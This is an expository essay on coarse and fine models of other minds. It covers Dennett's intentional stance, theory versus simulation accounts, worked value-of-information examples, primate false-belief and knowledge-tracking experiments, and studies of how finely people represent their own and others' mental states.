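# Coarse and Fine Models of Other Minds

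## What it means to model a mind in more or less detail

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute mental states such as beliefs and desires to others, and to use them to predict what others will do. Philosophers and psychologists also call it mindreading, mentalizing or folk psychology. Anyone who predicts another person's behavior this way uses a model of that person's mind, and the model can contain very little detail or a great deal.

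Suppose a woman comes round a corner and sees her bus at the stop, fifty metres away, with its doors open. She can use three models of the driver to predict whether he will wait if she runs, and they don't all give the same answer. The first is based on his role. Drivers on city routes have a timetable, and most pull out once the people at the stop are aboard, so he probably won't wait. The second is based on his beliefs and desires. He has just looked in his mirror, so he knows she is coming, and he is two minutes early and wants to lose the time, so he will wait. The third is based on her experience of him. He is the Thursday driver, who has shut the doors in her face three times, whether he was early or late, so he probably won't wait.

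A model's grain is how many differences it captures between minds, or between states of one mind. A coarse model groups many minds or states together, for example by type, role, skill level or broad mood. A fine model separates individuals, particular mental states or steps of a decision procedure. The woman's guess from the role is coarse. Her guess from belief and desire separates two states of one mind (he has seen her, or he has not) but would apply equally to any driver in the same seat. What she knows of the Thursday driver separates him from his colleagues but leaves out what he is thinking today. So a model can be fine in one respect and coarse in another, and "more detail" means little unless we specify what the detail is about.

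Grain is different from depth of recursion, though the two are easy to confuse. Depth is the number of nested steps of "she thinks that I think" in a model. A driver who thinks people won't bother to run because they expect him to leave has a nested model of a completely generic passenger. Depth matters most in games, where each player's best move depends on the other's.

A model can be detailed without being accurate. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) mentions astrology as a strategy for predicting people. Astrology starts from the date and hour of a person's birth, which already sorts each year's births into 8,760 kinds. This makes it a very fine model, but its distinctions are useless for prediction.

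### Dennett's three stances

Dennett is best known in this field for his account of how a model can leave out nearly everything about a mind and still predict well. He gave the first version in *Intentional Systems* (1971), where he distinguished three ways someone playing against a chess computer might predict its moves.

From the physical stance, the player works from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the energy through the circuits to its reply. Dennett calls this a "pointless and herculean labor", though it would work in principle. From the design stance, the player ignores what the machine is made of, assumes each part does its job, and works through the program's instructions. Almost anyone can predict in this way when an alarm clock will ring by glancing at its face, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. If someone has pumped the clock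 full of liquid helium, only the physical stance will help. From the intentional stance, the player treats the machine as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and asks what it would be best for such an agent to do. By 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design, so an opponent's best hope was to look for the best move and expect the machine to play it.

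Each step away from physics makes prediction far less work but adds a way for it to fail. Design-stance predictions fail when something breaks. Intentional-stance predictions fail then too, and also when everything works as designed but the design is poor.

In *True Believers* Dennett describes the intentional procedure. The predictor first attributes to the system belief in every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. The predictor then attributes the desires the system ought to have. For a person, these are survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, plus whatever the person believes to be a means to them. False beliefs and strange desires need a special explanation of how they arose. Finally, the predictor assumes that the system will do what serves those desires given those beliefs.

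This kind of prediction uses very little information about the individual. The predictor needs to know what kind of creature it is and its place in the world, and adds individual detail mostly to correct predictions that fail. Dennett observes that when a prediction about someone fails, we first suppose that he did not hear or did not know something. We may also adjust our idea of what he wants, and we doubt his rationality only after that. If none of these adjustments works, we may rely on a record of how that person responds, which is a kind of design stance applied to a human being. Dennett's example is an asylum attendant managing a patient who obsessively does the opposite of what anyone suggests. The woman's view of the Thursday driver is a mild case of this.

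A model with so little detail can still predict behavior because it rules out most of the options. Chess is again the clearest example. A typical position allows very many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen have any merit. A predictor who assumes a sensible opponent can discard the rest without knowing how the opponent thinks. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, estimated that this rules out about ninety percent of the legal moves. Someone using the intentional stance cannot predict a stock trader's exact purchases or the exact words of a politician's speech, but may well be able to predict that the trader will not buy utilities today and that the politician will side with the unions against his party.

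Dennett regards this vagueness as a strength. A prediction that does not depend on the details still holds when they change, so it can serve as a premise for the next prediction. Suppose the US secretary of state announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB. Nothing like it has ever happened, yet anyone can foresee that the President would confer with the Cabinet and relieve him of his duties, and that a news conference would follow, then editorials and letters to the editors about them. No imaginable extension of physics or biology could predict the last of these events from the first.

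Dennett defends the point against an objection he credits to Robert Nozick, in which Martians are clever enough to predict human bodies particle by particle, without attributing beliefs to anyone. Dennett replies that they would miss something real. Watching a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, they would foresee every motion of his fingers but fail to see that countless other motions, by countless other people, would have had the same effect on the market. In another example, a human overhears Mrs. Gardner on the telephone and learns that the caller will be home within the hour with the boss and should pick up some wine. The listener predicts that a car will pull into the drive and two people will get out, with a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian can reach the same prediction only by computing the whole journey, including the braking that prevents a collision at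 an intersection five miles away.

These are armchair cases, and Dennett picked predictions that come easily. He did not count how often the strategy fails, and he grants that it gives no clear verdict on people who deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs. He says it works because evolution has made people roughly rational, an explanation he calls true but uninformative because it leaves the machinery unexplained. The 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) reports a newer objection from the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who argues that the belief-desire model deals badly with habits, fast skilled performance and many actions driven by feeling. Such behavior makes up a good part of anyone's day, and a record of the individual would probably add the most there, because a habit can be perfectly regular and have no current reason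 behind it.

### Theory or simulation

Dennett describes a strategy and leaves open what goes on in the head of a person who uses it. Two accounts have dominated that question since the 1980s. According to theory-theory, people hold a body of mostly tacit general principles about minds, for instance that someone who wants a thing and believes that some act will get it will, other things being equal, do that act. They predict by applying the principles to the case. According to simulation theory, people feed the other's beliefs and goals into their own decision-making as pretend inputs, let it run, and attribute the result to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates the contrast with an aeroplane in certain weather. An engineer can infer its behaviour from its specifications and aerodynamic theory, or build a model and run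 a simulation. (The phrase "theory of mind" seems to favour the first account before any argument, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* warns. Here it is only a name for the capacity.)

The accounts differ in where detail comes from. On theory-theory, predictors need a stored principle or fact for every distinction they draw between people. Simulators get a lot of detail from their own minds without stored principles or facts about people, but that detail is about themselves. By default they make no adjustment for the other person, which works well enough when the two are much alike and face the same situation. To predict that an acquaintance will vote for a candidate they find absurd, they have to recall things she has said, or how she dresses and what she eats, and try to think from there while holding their own preference in check. Simulation theorists say that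 suppressing one's own view is hard, so they predict egocentric errors, in which people ascribe to others what they themselves would think. Such errors are common. A standard example is the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to assume that others know what we know.

Simulation also has limits. The philosopher Jane Heal points out that predicting how a drug will affect someone's state of mind takes information about the drug, and that imagining having taken it is not enough. Many researchers now expect a hybrid of the two accounts, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the evidence does not yet show how much each contributes.

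### What detail is worth

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series of dots. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects a high rate of error. Brown has found some order in what Jones dismisses as noise, so he expects an error rate of perhaps 5 percent but has to do much harder calculations. Although Brown predicts better, Jones may get as rich or richer, because his sloppy system lets him place more bets at good odds. Dennett thinks this trade-off is everywhere in nature, and borrows an example from the philosopher William Wimsatt, in which an insect-eating bird tracks individual insects while an anteater averages over the area where the ants are.

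A short formula makes the trade-off exact. Call the groups that a fine model tells apart its cells. Then

**V = Σ p(c) · U(c) − U₀ − k**

where the sum runs over the cells, p(c) is the share of cases that fall in cell c, U(c) is the expected payoff of the best act for that cell, U₀ is the expected payoff of the best single act for all cases together, and k is the cost of telling the cells apart. Apart from the cost, this is what decision theorists call the value of information.

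Suppose someone can either make a risky offer, which yields 10 if the other person accepts and 0 otherwise, or choose a safe act that yields 5. Two types of people are equally common. One accepts with probability 0.9, the other with probability 0.3. A coarse modeller knows only the average probability, 0.6, so makes the offer to everyone and gets 6 on average. A fine modeller can tell the types apart, so makes the offer to the first type, for an expected 9, and chooses the safe act with the second, for 5, which averages 7. Telling the types apart therefore adds 1 to the average payoff, and is worthwhile if the effort of doing so subtracts less than 1.

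Now let the second type accept with probability 0.6. The coarse modeller sees an average of 0.75, makes the offer to everyone and earns 7.5. The fine modeller expects 9 from one type and 6 from the other, both better than 5, so also makes the offer to everyone and earns the same amount. The fine model still predicts better. If each modeller states a probability of acceptance, the expected squared error is 0.165 for the fine modeller and 0.1875 for the coarse one.

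The third row below uses the original types again, with the safe payoff lowered to 2. "Correct" means the share of cases in which a plain guess of "accept" or "decline" is right.

| Acceptance rates | Safe act pays | Coarse earns | Fine earns | Coarse correct | Fine correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 60% | 80% |

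In the last row, the fine model is right twenty percentage points more often but earns no more than the coarse one. The payoffs set a switching point, the acceptance rate at which the offer and the safe act are equally good. This point is 0.5 when the safe payoff is 5, and 0.2 when it is 2. A finer model increases earnings only if it puts some cell on the other side of that point from the average. If the next bus is an hour away and running would leave the woman only a little out of breath, she should run whoever is driving.

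Ignoring the resources spent on modelling, V cannot fall below zero, since a modeller who knows more can always act as if she did not. This holds only if being modelled does not change the other party's behaviour, as it would a poker opponent's, and if the modeller's probabilities are right. The second condition is hard for a fine model to meet.

### Fine models and thin data

A modeller usually has to estimate the rates from past cases, and finer cells contain fewer cases each. In *Optimal categorization*, Mohlin (2014) considers someone who sorts past experience into categories and predicts that a new case will match the average of its category. Enlarging a category makes its average less subject to chance, but groups together cases that are less alike. Categories should therefore be larger where outcomes are noisy, and smaller where the true average changes quickly from one kind of case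 to the next. They should also get smaller as past cases accumulate. The economics paper *Categorization and Coordination* likewise finds that coarse categories can be optimal for someone with few past experiences.

A modeller needs enough data before separating the two types in the example improves prediction. Suppose the modeller has seen n people of each type and must choose between one pooled average and two separate ones. The separate averages have lower expected squared error once n exceeds (v₁ + v₂)/d², where d is the gap between the two acceptance rates and v₁ and v₂ are the variances of a single response in each type, equal to p(1 − p) for an acceptance rate p. For rates of 0.9 and 0.3, one observation of each type is enough. For 0.9 and 0.6 it takes four, and for 0.8 and 0.7 it takes thirty-eight. In the last case, a modeller with fewer than thirty-seven observations of each type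 will predict better on average by pooling them, even though the types differ.

A finer model can also lower payoffs. If the acceptance rates are again 0.9 and 0.6 and the safe act again yields 5, consider a modeller who has seen each type once. This modeller repeats the offer to a type that accepted and plays safe with a type that declined, earning 8.6 from the first type and 5.6 from the second, or 7.1 on average. A modeller who knows only the overall rate of 75 percent earns 7.5.

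The difficulty is worst when each individual is treated as a separate category. The woman has only three slammed doors by which to judge the Thursday driver, but years of experience with bus drivers in general. Statisticians commonly compromise by starting from the group's rate and moving towards the individual's as they collect more observations of that individual.

A fine model can fit the past closely and still have the problem, because a flexible enough model will fit almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore evaluates an economic model by how restrictive it is as well as how well it predicts. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes one way to measure restrictiveness, which is to generate artificial data sets and see how closely the model can approximate them. A model that does well on all of them rules out very little, so its success on the real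 data is only weak evidence in its favor.

### Baseline and ceiling

Knowing that a model predicts someone correctly 75 percent of the time doesn't tell us how good it is unless we also know how well we could predict them without it. Dennett's example is the lectern in the room where he was speaking. If we treat it as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, we can predict its behaviour perfectly, but we already knew that it would stay put.

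The baseline is the accuracy reached without any information about the individual. The choice of baseline affects how good a model looks. If 80 percent of people answer yes to a question, a coin toss predicts half of the answers correctly, and a rule that always predicts yes gets 80 percent right. A model that scores 78 percent does much better than the coin toss but slightly worse than the rule.

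At the other end is the best that any model could do. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) uses the term "irreducible error" for the error that even the best possible rule would make from the same facts. A model's completeness is its improvement over a naive rule divided by the largest possible improvement. If the naive rule errs in 40 percent of cases, the model in 25 and the best possible rule in 20, completeness is 15/20, or 0.75. The irreducible error depends on which facts the model uses, so a model of bus drivers that uses only their role might be 95 percent complete and still predict worse than a half-complete model that uses who the driver is.

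Nobody knows the best possible rule for predicting an individual person's answers, so researchers often substitute the self-consistency ceiling. They ask the person the same questions twice, some time apart, and count how often the later answers match the earlier ones. Suppose a person repeats 80 percent of her answers, a model of her gets 70 percent right, and the baseline gets 55 percent. Dividing 70 by 80 gives the model a score of 0.875, which looks high partly because the baseline alone scores 0.69 on that scale. Counting only the gain over the baseline gives (70 − 55)/(80 − 55), or 0.6.

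Despite its name, the ceiling is not a strict upper limit. If a person answers yes to a question 80 percent of the time, at random, two of her answers will agree 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always predicts yes will be right 80 percent of the time, so it predicts her answers better than another of her own answers would, even though it contains only her most common answer.

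## Apes and monkeys tracking what others know

The woman at the bus stop expected the driver to wait partly because he had looked in his mirror and so knew she was coming. She didn't need to build a separate picture of the street as he saw it. She already knew she was coming, and only had to note that he knew it too. Psychologists call this factive mindreading, after "factive" verbs such as "know", which apply only to truths. (Someone can believe that the bus has left when it hasn't, but can't know it.) Some researchers think that monkeys, and perhaps apes, track other minds only in this way.

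Attributing beliefs takes a finer model. Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources*, illustrate the difference with Alice and Bob, who are in a room with an apple on the table. Alice can store the fact about the apple once, with a tag showing that Bob knows it too, or she can store a separate item, "Bob thinks there is an apple on the table". The separate item takes more cognitive resources, but she needs it to represent Bob as mistaking the apple for an orange, because the tag can only show whether he knows about the apple.

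The two models often predict the same thing. Suppose a chimpanzee watches a keeper put a banana in the first of three boxes. The chimpanzee sees everything that happens, but a rival may not.

| What the rival sees | Knowledge model predicts | Belief model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The banana going into box 1, where it stays | Box 1 | Box 1 |
| Nothing | Any box | Any box |
| The banana going into box 1, but not the keeper moving it to box 2 | Any box | Box 1 |
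| The banana going into box 1, but not the keeper taking it out and putting it back | Any box | Box 1 |

The models make different predictions only when the keeper does something the rival doesn't see. If the keeper moves the banana, the rival has a false belief. If the keeper takes the banana out and puts it back, the rival's belief is true by luck, which philosophers call a Gettier case and mostly don't count as knowledge. An observer who relies on tags removes the rival's tag when the banana comes out, and doesn't restore it when the banana goes back. Experimenters find this case useful because it also exposes a still cruder model, on which others go where the food is. That model would correctly predict that the rival goes to box 1 when the keeper puts the banana back.

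### What a rival has seen

Much of the evidence comes from contests over food. Chimpanzees are more willing to go for food that a dominant animal can't see, or didn't see anyone hide. *Knowledge before Belief* (Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues, 2021) reviews these contests and describes one by Kaminski and colleagues (2008) that comes close to the banana scene. The chimpanzees went for the better food less often when their competitor had seen where it ended up than when the competitor had a false belief about its location. But they went for it just as often when the experimenter had only taken it out and put it back while the competitor was away as they did in the false-belief case. A chimpanzee that attributed beliefs should have treated these last two situations differently, because the competitor would search the wrong container in the false-belief case and the right one in the other.

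In a 2009 study from the same review, Krachun and colleagues let chimpanzees and bonobos see a human competitor watching as food was hidden in one of two containers, but the apes couldn't see which one. The experimenter then swapped the containers in full view. The apes preferred the container the competitor reached for, so they apparently treated him as knowing something they didn't. This takes slightly more than tagging facts one already knows, since the apes didn't know where the food was. When the experimenter swapped the containers behind the competitor's back, the competitor reached for the wrong one. The apes should then have chosen the other container but failed to, although five-year-old children manage it.

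Monkeys show a similar pattern. Rhesus monkeys steal food from people who can't see it, or who can't hear them coming. Marticorena and colleagues (2011) tested what monkeys expect by measuring how long they looked, on the principle that animals look longer at what surprises them. The monkeys looked longer when a person who had seen an object go into a box reached into the wrong one. If the object had moved while the person looked away, the monkeys looked equally long whichever box she reached into, as if they had no expectation. Monkeys also fail to predict where a person will reach when the person's belief is true by luck, which counts against the idea that they just expect people to go where things are.

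The null results are unlikely to mean only that the task was too hard to follow, because the animals pass closely matched versions in which the other party has knowledge. The results for monkeys are also no longer entirely negative. In 2020, Hayashi and colleagues reported that macaques' gaze anticipated actions based on false beliefs.

### Apes watching a mistaken actor

The best-known evidence that apes have a finer model comes from eye-tracking. In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), Krupenye, Kano and colleagues showed films to chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. In one film, a man watches an apelike character, King Kong, hide in one of two haystacks. King Kong then moves to the other haystack, either while the man watches or after the man has left, and finally runs off while the man is away. The man returns and walks towards a point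 between the haystacks. Both haystacks are empty by then, so an ape that expects people to search where things are has no reason to look at either.

Of the 40 apes that saw this film, 30 looked at one of the haystacks, and 20 of those looked first at the one where the man would wrongly expect to find King Kong (p = 0.098). In another film, with a stolen stone and two boxes, 17 of 22 apes looked first at the box the man would wrongly choose (p = 0.016). The 29 apes that saw both films showed a clear combined preference for the place the man would wrongly choose (p = 0.001), whereas a pure knowledge model predicts an even split.

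The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed that general, nonsocial cues in the films had guided the apes' eyes. Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2017), in *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis*, therefore ran an inanimate version of the task. The apes followed the events but made far fewer anticipatory looks and showed no significant preference for the correct place.

The behaviour-rule objection is harder to answer. Apes may have learned, or been born with, the rule that agents search for things where they last saw them, and may represent nothing about anyone's mind. Krupenye and colleagues accept that such a rule could in principle explain success in any false-belief test in which an object changes place. In these films, the rule is no coarser than belief attribution, since both predict that the man will search the same haystack, and an ape that only wanted to know where he would go could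 use either. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter needs a case in which the visible behaviour is identical and only the mental state differs.

In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019) let 24 apes discover that they could see through a cloth barrier from close up. Another 23 apes discovered that they couldn't see through theirs, which looked the same from a distance. All the apes then watched a film in which a man sees King Kong hide an object in a box, then goes behind the barrier while King Kong moves the object and takes it away. The apes that had learned the barrier was opaque spent more of their looking time on the box where the man had last seen the object (p = 0.019). The others had no significant preference, and the groups differed (p = 0.033).

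This is only weak evidence against the simple rule. Only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box, and their first looks, the main measure in 2016, showed no effect. In the opaque group, 7 of 13 apes looked first at the expected box, compared with 6 of 17 in the other group. Defenders of behaviour rules can also argue that the apes learned whether the barrier blocks a line of sight, then applied a rule about where agents last had a clear line of sight. Kano and colleagues grant this. They also discuss an intermediate model from Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill, in which the observer records where an agent last encountered each object. Unlike a knowledge tag, this record can hold an outdated location, but it can't represent a mistake about what an object is. The ape films don't test for such mistakes.

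Other barrier tests have given mixed results. Chimpanzees tried to steal food from behind a screen they knew was opaque more often than from behind an identical-looking one they had seen through, but they failed similar tests that involved begging or following someone's gaze. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (2024) reports a negative result for dogs.

The 2019 study also repeated part of the 2016 result, though with an overlapping team and many of the same apes. Attempts to repeat the infant experiment on which the ape films were based have been less successful. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (Schuwerk and colleagues, 2018) reports a failure to reproduce its effect in two- to three-year-olds. The 25-month-olds showed either no preference or a preference for the wrong door, depending on how the researchers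 scored their gaze. Kano and colleagues suggest that dramatic stories hold attention better. They may be right, but the measure's unreliability in children is a reason for caution about the ape results. Evidence from a different kind of task is therefore important. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann and colleagues, 2017) reports such evidence, though researchers dispute whether the apes needed to represent false beliefs.

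### Pointing for an ignorant partner

Even the knowledge model may credit primates with too much. An animal might register that another is aware of a fact but represent nothing else about the other's mind, in which case it would have no notion of ignorance. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested whether apes have a notion of ignorance.

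Three male bonobos each sat across a table from a human partner while someone else hid food under one of three cups. In familiarization trials, the partner saw where the food was hidden and always uncovered it, so the bonobo had no need to point. In test trials, a barrier that was either solid or had a window stood between the partner and the cups during the hiding. The partner then waited ten seconds, looking over the cups and asking aloud where the food was. Each bonobo had 24 trials with each type of barrier.

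The bonobos pointed sooner and more often when a solid barrier had kept their partner from seeing the hiding. The odds of pointing for a partner who had seen the hiding were 0.29 times the odds for one who had not (95 percent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.67). One bonobo, Nyota, took a control test and pointed more for an ignorant partner than for an empty seat, which suggests he was communicating and not just reaching. Catherine Crockford, who studies wild chimpanzees, told Michigan Public (2025) that the study was a valuable contribution and that at least two of the three animals showed the effect.

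Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, doubt that the bonobos represented ignorance. They imagine a prisoner chained in a dungeon, with the key lying nearby, who sees a stranger pass the window. The prisoner would point at the key even with no idea what the stranger knows. Likewise, a bonobo with no idea what its partner knows should point at the food, and would get as much of it as a bonobo that understood his ignorance. Royka and Santos therefore want evidence of a positive expectation, such as surprise when an ignorant person finds food on the first try among fifty hiding places. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Reply to Royka and Santos*, concede that their experiment alone can't exclude this reading.

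Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, offers an explanation based on reward. The bonobos had learned in the familiarization trials that food arrives without pointing, and the trials with the window looked much like those. With the solid barrier, a bonobo that didn't point got food only a third of the time. Townrow and Krupenye had looked for signs of learning and found none, but evidence from three animals with long experience of people can't settle whether learning explains the result.

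### Whether knowledge comes before belief

Philosophers have often treated knowledge as belief with something added, such as truth and justification. On that view, an animal that can't attribute beliefs can't attribute knowledge either. Phillips and colleagues argue instead that the ability to attribute knowledge comes first. Besides the primate work, they cite evidence that three-year-olds usually judge correctly what someone knows, while children pass false-belief tests only at four or later. Toddlers also say "know" before they say "think".

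Phillips and colleagues list four features of knowledge to show that primates track it and not merely what others see. Only truths can be known, a belief that is true by luck isn't knowledge, others can know things the observer doesn't, and knowledge can come through any sense or through inference. The lucky-belief failures and the swapped-container results fit this list, as does the finding that chimpanzees and macaques draw the same conclusions from what others hear as from what others see.

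Critics accept parts of this. Rakoczy and Proft (2022) answer the question in their title, *Knowledge before belief ascription?*, with "yes and no", depending on what kind of "knowledge" is meant. Sobel (2021), in *There's more to consider than knowledge and belief*, points to many cases in which belief seems to come first in children's development, while Bender and Gatewood (2021) argue that culture and language shape the relation between knowledge and belief. Nagel (2020), in *The distinctive character of knowledge*, is more sympathetic but sees a difficulty in explaining why an action should seem to come from knowledge rather than true belief, since anyone who knows something also believes it truly. The lucky-belief experiments help here because they remove the knowledge while keeping the true belief, but they do not show that an ape's category matches the human concept of knowledge in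 other respects.

### What the simpler model saves

Westra and Nagel proposed in 2021 that attributing knowledge takes less effort than attributing belief because the observer can link the other mind to her own representation of the world, instead of forming a separate one. deAlwis (2025), in *SSPP 2025*, disputes that explanation, but Quillien and Taylor-Davies show formally how reusing one's own representation can save effort.

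In their model an observer predicts which of three boxes an actor will choose. Three variables matter: A, whether the actor saw an item go into a box; B, which box that was; and D, whether the item later went to a random box, possibly the same one, without the actor seeing. The observer already knows S, the item's present location, because it may want the item itself. It compresses A, D and B into an internal state Z, then predicts the actor's choice Y from Z and S. The best observer is the one that maximizes

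**I(Y; Z | S), subject to I(A, D, B; Z) ≤ C**

Here I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first expression is what Z adds to the prediction for an observer who already has S. The constraint limits the information Z can take in to C, the observer's capacity. Since B, the content of the actor's belief, is usually the same as S, storing B mostly duplicates what the observer already has. An observer with limited capacity does better to store whether the actor is in touch with S.

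The saving depends on how often beliefs are false. In the paper's main simulations, the actor sees the hiding 20 percent of the time and an unseen move follows 5 percent of the time, so both happen in 1 percent of cases. The table shows what three idealized observers require at these rates, and at rates of 80 and 50 percent, for an actor that never picks a box by mistake. "Gain" is the share of the possible improvement in prediction over an observer that knows only S.

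| What the observer stores | Bits (rare moves) | Gain (rare) | Bits (common moves) | Gain (common) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the actor knows | 0.70 | 94% | 0.97 | 40% |
| Whether the actor knows, plus the believed box after an unseen move | 0.80 | 100% | 2.16 | 100% |
| The believed box, always | 1.04 | 100% | 1.99 | 100% |

When unseen moves are rare, the knowledge model gives nearly all the benefit of always storing the belief and needs two-thirds as much storage, but it gives less than half the benefit when they are common. It also does better by comparison when there are more boxes, because a belief then has more possible contents.

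The gain from attributing beliefs can be even smaller when measured by correct bets. If the item is rarely moved, an observer that had to bet on a single box would win 46.7 percent of its bets by attributing beliefs, and 46 percent by always choosing the item's actual location. Tracking knowledge wouldn't improve on 46 percent either, but it would show the observer when the actor's choice is uncertain, which matters to an animal deciding whether to take food or to point.

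Quillien and Taylor-Davies ran their optimized observers through the four situations in the banana scene. An observer with a capacity of 0.5 expected a knowing actor to choose correctly and had no particular expectation for an ignorant one. When the actor had a false belief, the observer spread its prediction almost evenly, much as monkeys do. It did the same when the actor's belief was true by luck, so it did worse there than an observer with no capacity, which always leans towards the item's real location. When representing S also used up capacity, factive mindreading did not emerge.

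The simulations use rates of ignorance and deception set by hand, so they show that the knowledge model can be the best use of limited capacity, but not that wild primates live under such rates. The model also doesn't reproduce the way young children fail. Children expect the mistaken person to search where the object really is, and this bias is much stronger than the simulated observer's.

An observer with a capacity of 1 passed all four tests. When unseen moves were rare, it came close to the middle row of the table, tracking knowledge by default and storing a belief only when knowledge would mislead. Quillien and Taylor-Davies suspect that human adults do the same. They cite experiments in which people answered questions about what someone knows at least as fast as questions about what someone believes, which would be surprising if they had to work out the belief first.

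## How finely people represent each other's mental states

Human adults distinguish between more mental states than knowledge and false belief. A manager who knows that a colleague wrongly believes he is about to lose his job may also consider whether he is frightened, angry, ashamed or partly relieved, or she may just think of him as upset. Psychologists have studied how finely people make these distinctions by measuring how similar a person's representations of different mental states are.

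Thornton, Weaverdyck and colleagues (2019), in *People represent their own mental states more distinctly than those of others*, proposed that people draw finer distinctions among their own mental states than among other people's. Someone might distinguish her own melancholy, despair and ennui, but lump all three together in a friend. The idea extends an older finding that people see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own.

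### Measuring grain in the brain and in ratings

In Study 1, 30 people made a long series of choices in a brain scanner. On each trial, they saw the name of a mental state, such as awe, and two pictures, such as whales and an aurora. They chose the picture more likely to produce that state, either in themselves or in a distant person. The researchers invented a distant person for each participant, whose politics, religion, hobbies and college major differed from the participant's own.

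The scanner estimates activity in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, so when someone thinks about their own awe, each brain region yields a list of numbers. Thinking about their own uneasiness yields another list, and the correlation between the two measures how similar the patterns are. If the patterns were identical, the region's activity would not distinguish awe from uneasiness. Thirty states make 435 pairs, and the higher the average correlation across all of them, the more coarsely the region represents that person's states.

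In the brain regions that respond to thoughts about mental states, the average correlation was 0.016 higher for the distant person than for the self. The difference was small but fairly consistent. On average, it was 0.46 times its standard deviation across participants (d = 0.46). If the participants' differences follow a normal curve, about two in three people would show the effect.

Study 2 used 35 new participants, 25 different states and written scenarios instead of pictures. It also added a close person, a friend or relative whom the participant named. In Study 3, which did not use a scanner, 46 participants rated on a six-point scale how similar two states, such as embarrassment and sleepiness, were for each of the three people. Study 4 repeated this with 346 participants but left out the self. For each pair of people, the table shows how much more alike the states appeared in the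 more distant person's mind.

| Comparison | Study 1 (brain) | Study 2 (brain) | Study 3 (ratings) | Study 4 (ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self and distant person | d = 0.46, p = 0.017 | d = 0.82, p < 0.00003 | 0.18 points, p = 0.040 | not tested |
| Self and close person | not tested | d = 0.64, p < 0.0006 | 0.13 points, p = 0.18 | not tested |
| Close and distant person | not tested | d = 0.10, p > 0.57 | 0.05 points, p = 0.63 | 0.23 points, p = 0.000013 |

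The brain data support the claim that people represent their own mental states more finely than those of anyone else, including close friends and family. The evidence that they also represent a friend's states more finely than a stranger's is much weaker. That effect was absent in Studies 2 and 3 and appeared only in Study 4, for which Thornton and colleagues had picked the ten states with the largest difference between close and distant people in Study 3. This selection improved the chance of finding an effect, but they acknowledge that the result may not hold for mental states in general.

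The effects on ratings are also tiny. In Study 3, people rated two states as 0.15 points more alike in others than in themselves. Whose mind they rated accounted for 0.2 percent of the variation in ratings (marginal R²) in Study 3 and 0.5 percent in Study 4. Someone asked how similar embarrassment and sleepiness are gives nearly the same answer no matter whose mind the question is about.

The brain effects are larger relative to the variation between people but harder to interpret, because noisy activity also lowers the correlation between patterns. Thinking about oneself raised activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and lowered it in the medial parietal cortex, yet both regions separated a participant's own states more sharply. This counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that the overall level of activity drives the effect.

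None of the four studies measured accuracy. People often misjudge their own feelings and traits, so a fine model of oneself may still be wrong.

### A map with three dimensions

A model of someone's mental states could place them all on a few scales instead of treating each state as a separate item. *Brain-wide representation of social knowledge* describes a 2016 experiment in which the psychologists Diana Tamir, Mark Thornton and colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered up to 60 states in others, from drunkenness to satisfaction. Three dimensions explained a significant part of the variation in brain responses. Rationality separates thinking from feeling, social impact separates intense or social states such as love and envy from the rest, and valence separates pleasant states from unpleasant ones.

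The map is coarse because it ignores any difference between two states that its scales don't measure. But how close two states are on the map helps predict which state comes next. Awe and joy, for example, are close together. In *Intuition for other people's emotional dynamics*, Thornton explains how he and Tamir tested whether people can use one state to predict the next. They took existing records in which volunteers had reported their feelings repeatedly over days or weeks, and calculated how often each emotion followed every other emotion. Online participants, who knew only that someone was feeling, say, excited, then rated how likely that person was to feel happy next.

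Thornton and Tamir (2017) found in *Mental models accurately predict emotion transitions* that participants' ratings of emotion transitions correlated with the recorded rates across five data sets. Participants' mental models could predict emotions up to two transitions ahead better than chance. Valence, social impact and rationality each contributed to this accuracy, but neither these dimensions nor the overall similarity of two emotions fully explained it. Participants also knew something that these measures leave out. They may know, for instance, that guilty people tend to become ashamed, as well as that guilt and shame are alike.

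This is accuracy about people in general. Suppose that 30 percent of tired people are frustrated the next time they report their feelings and 10 percent are cheerful. A rater who gives exactly these figures has a perfect model of these transitions but can't tell which tired people will be frustrated. The current state also becomes less useful for prediction over time. In *How far in the future can we predict others' affective states?*, Cappello, Lettieri and colleagues (2021) asked 62 people to rate transitions over intervals from 15 minutes to 4 days. The ratings became less certain as the interval grew.

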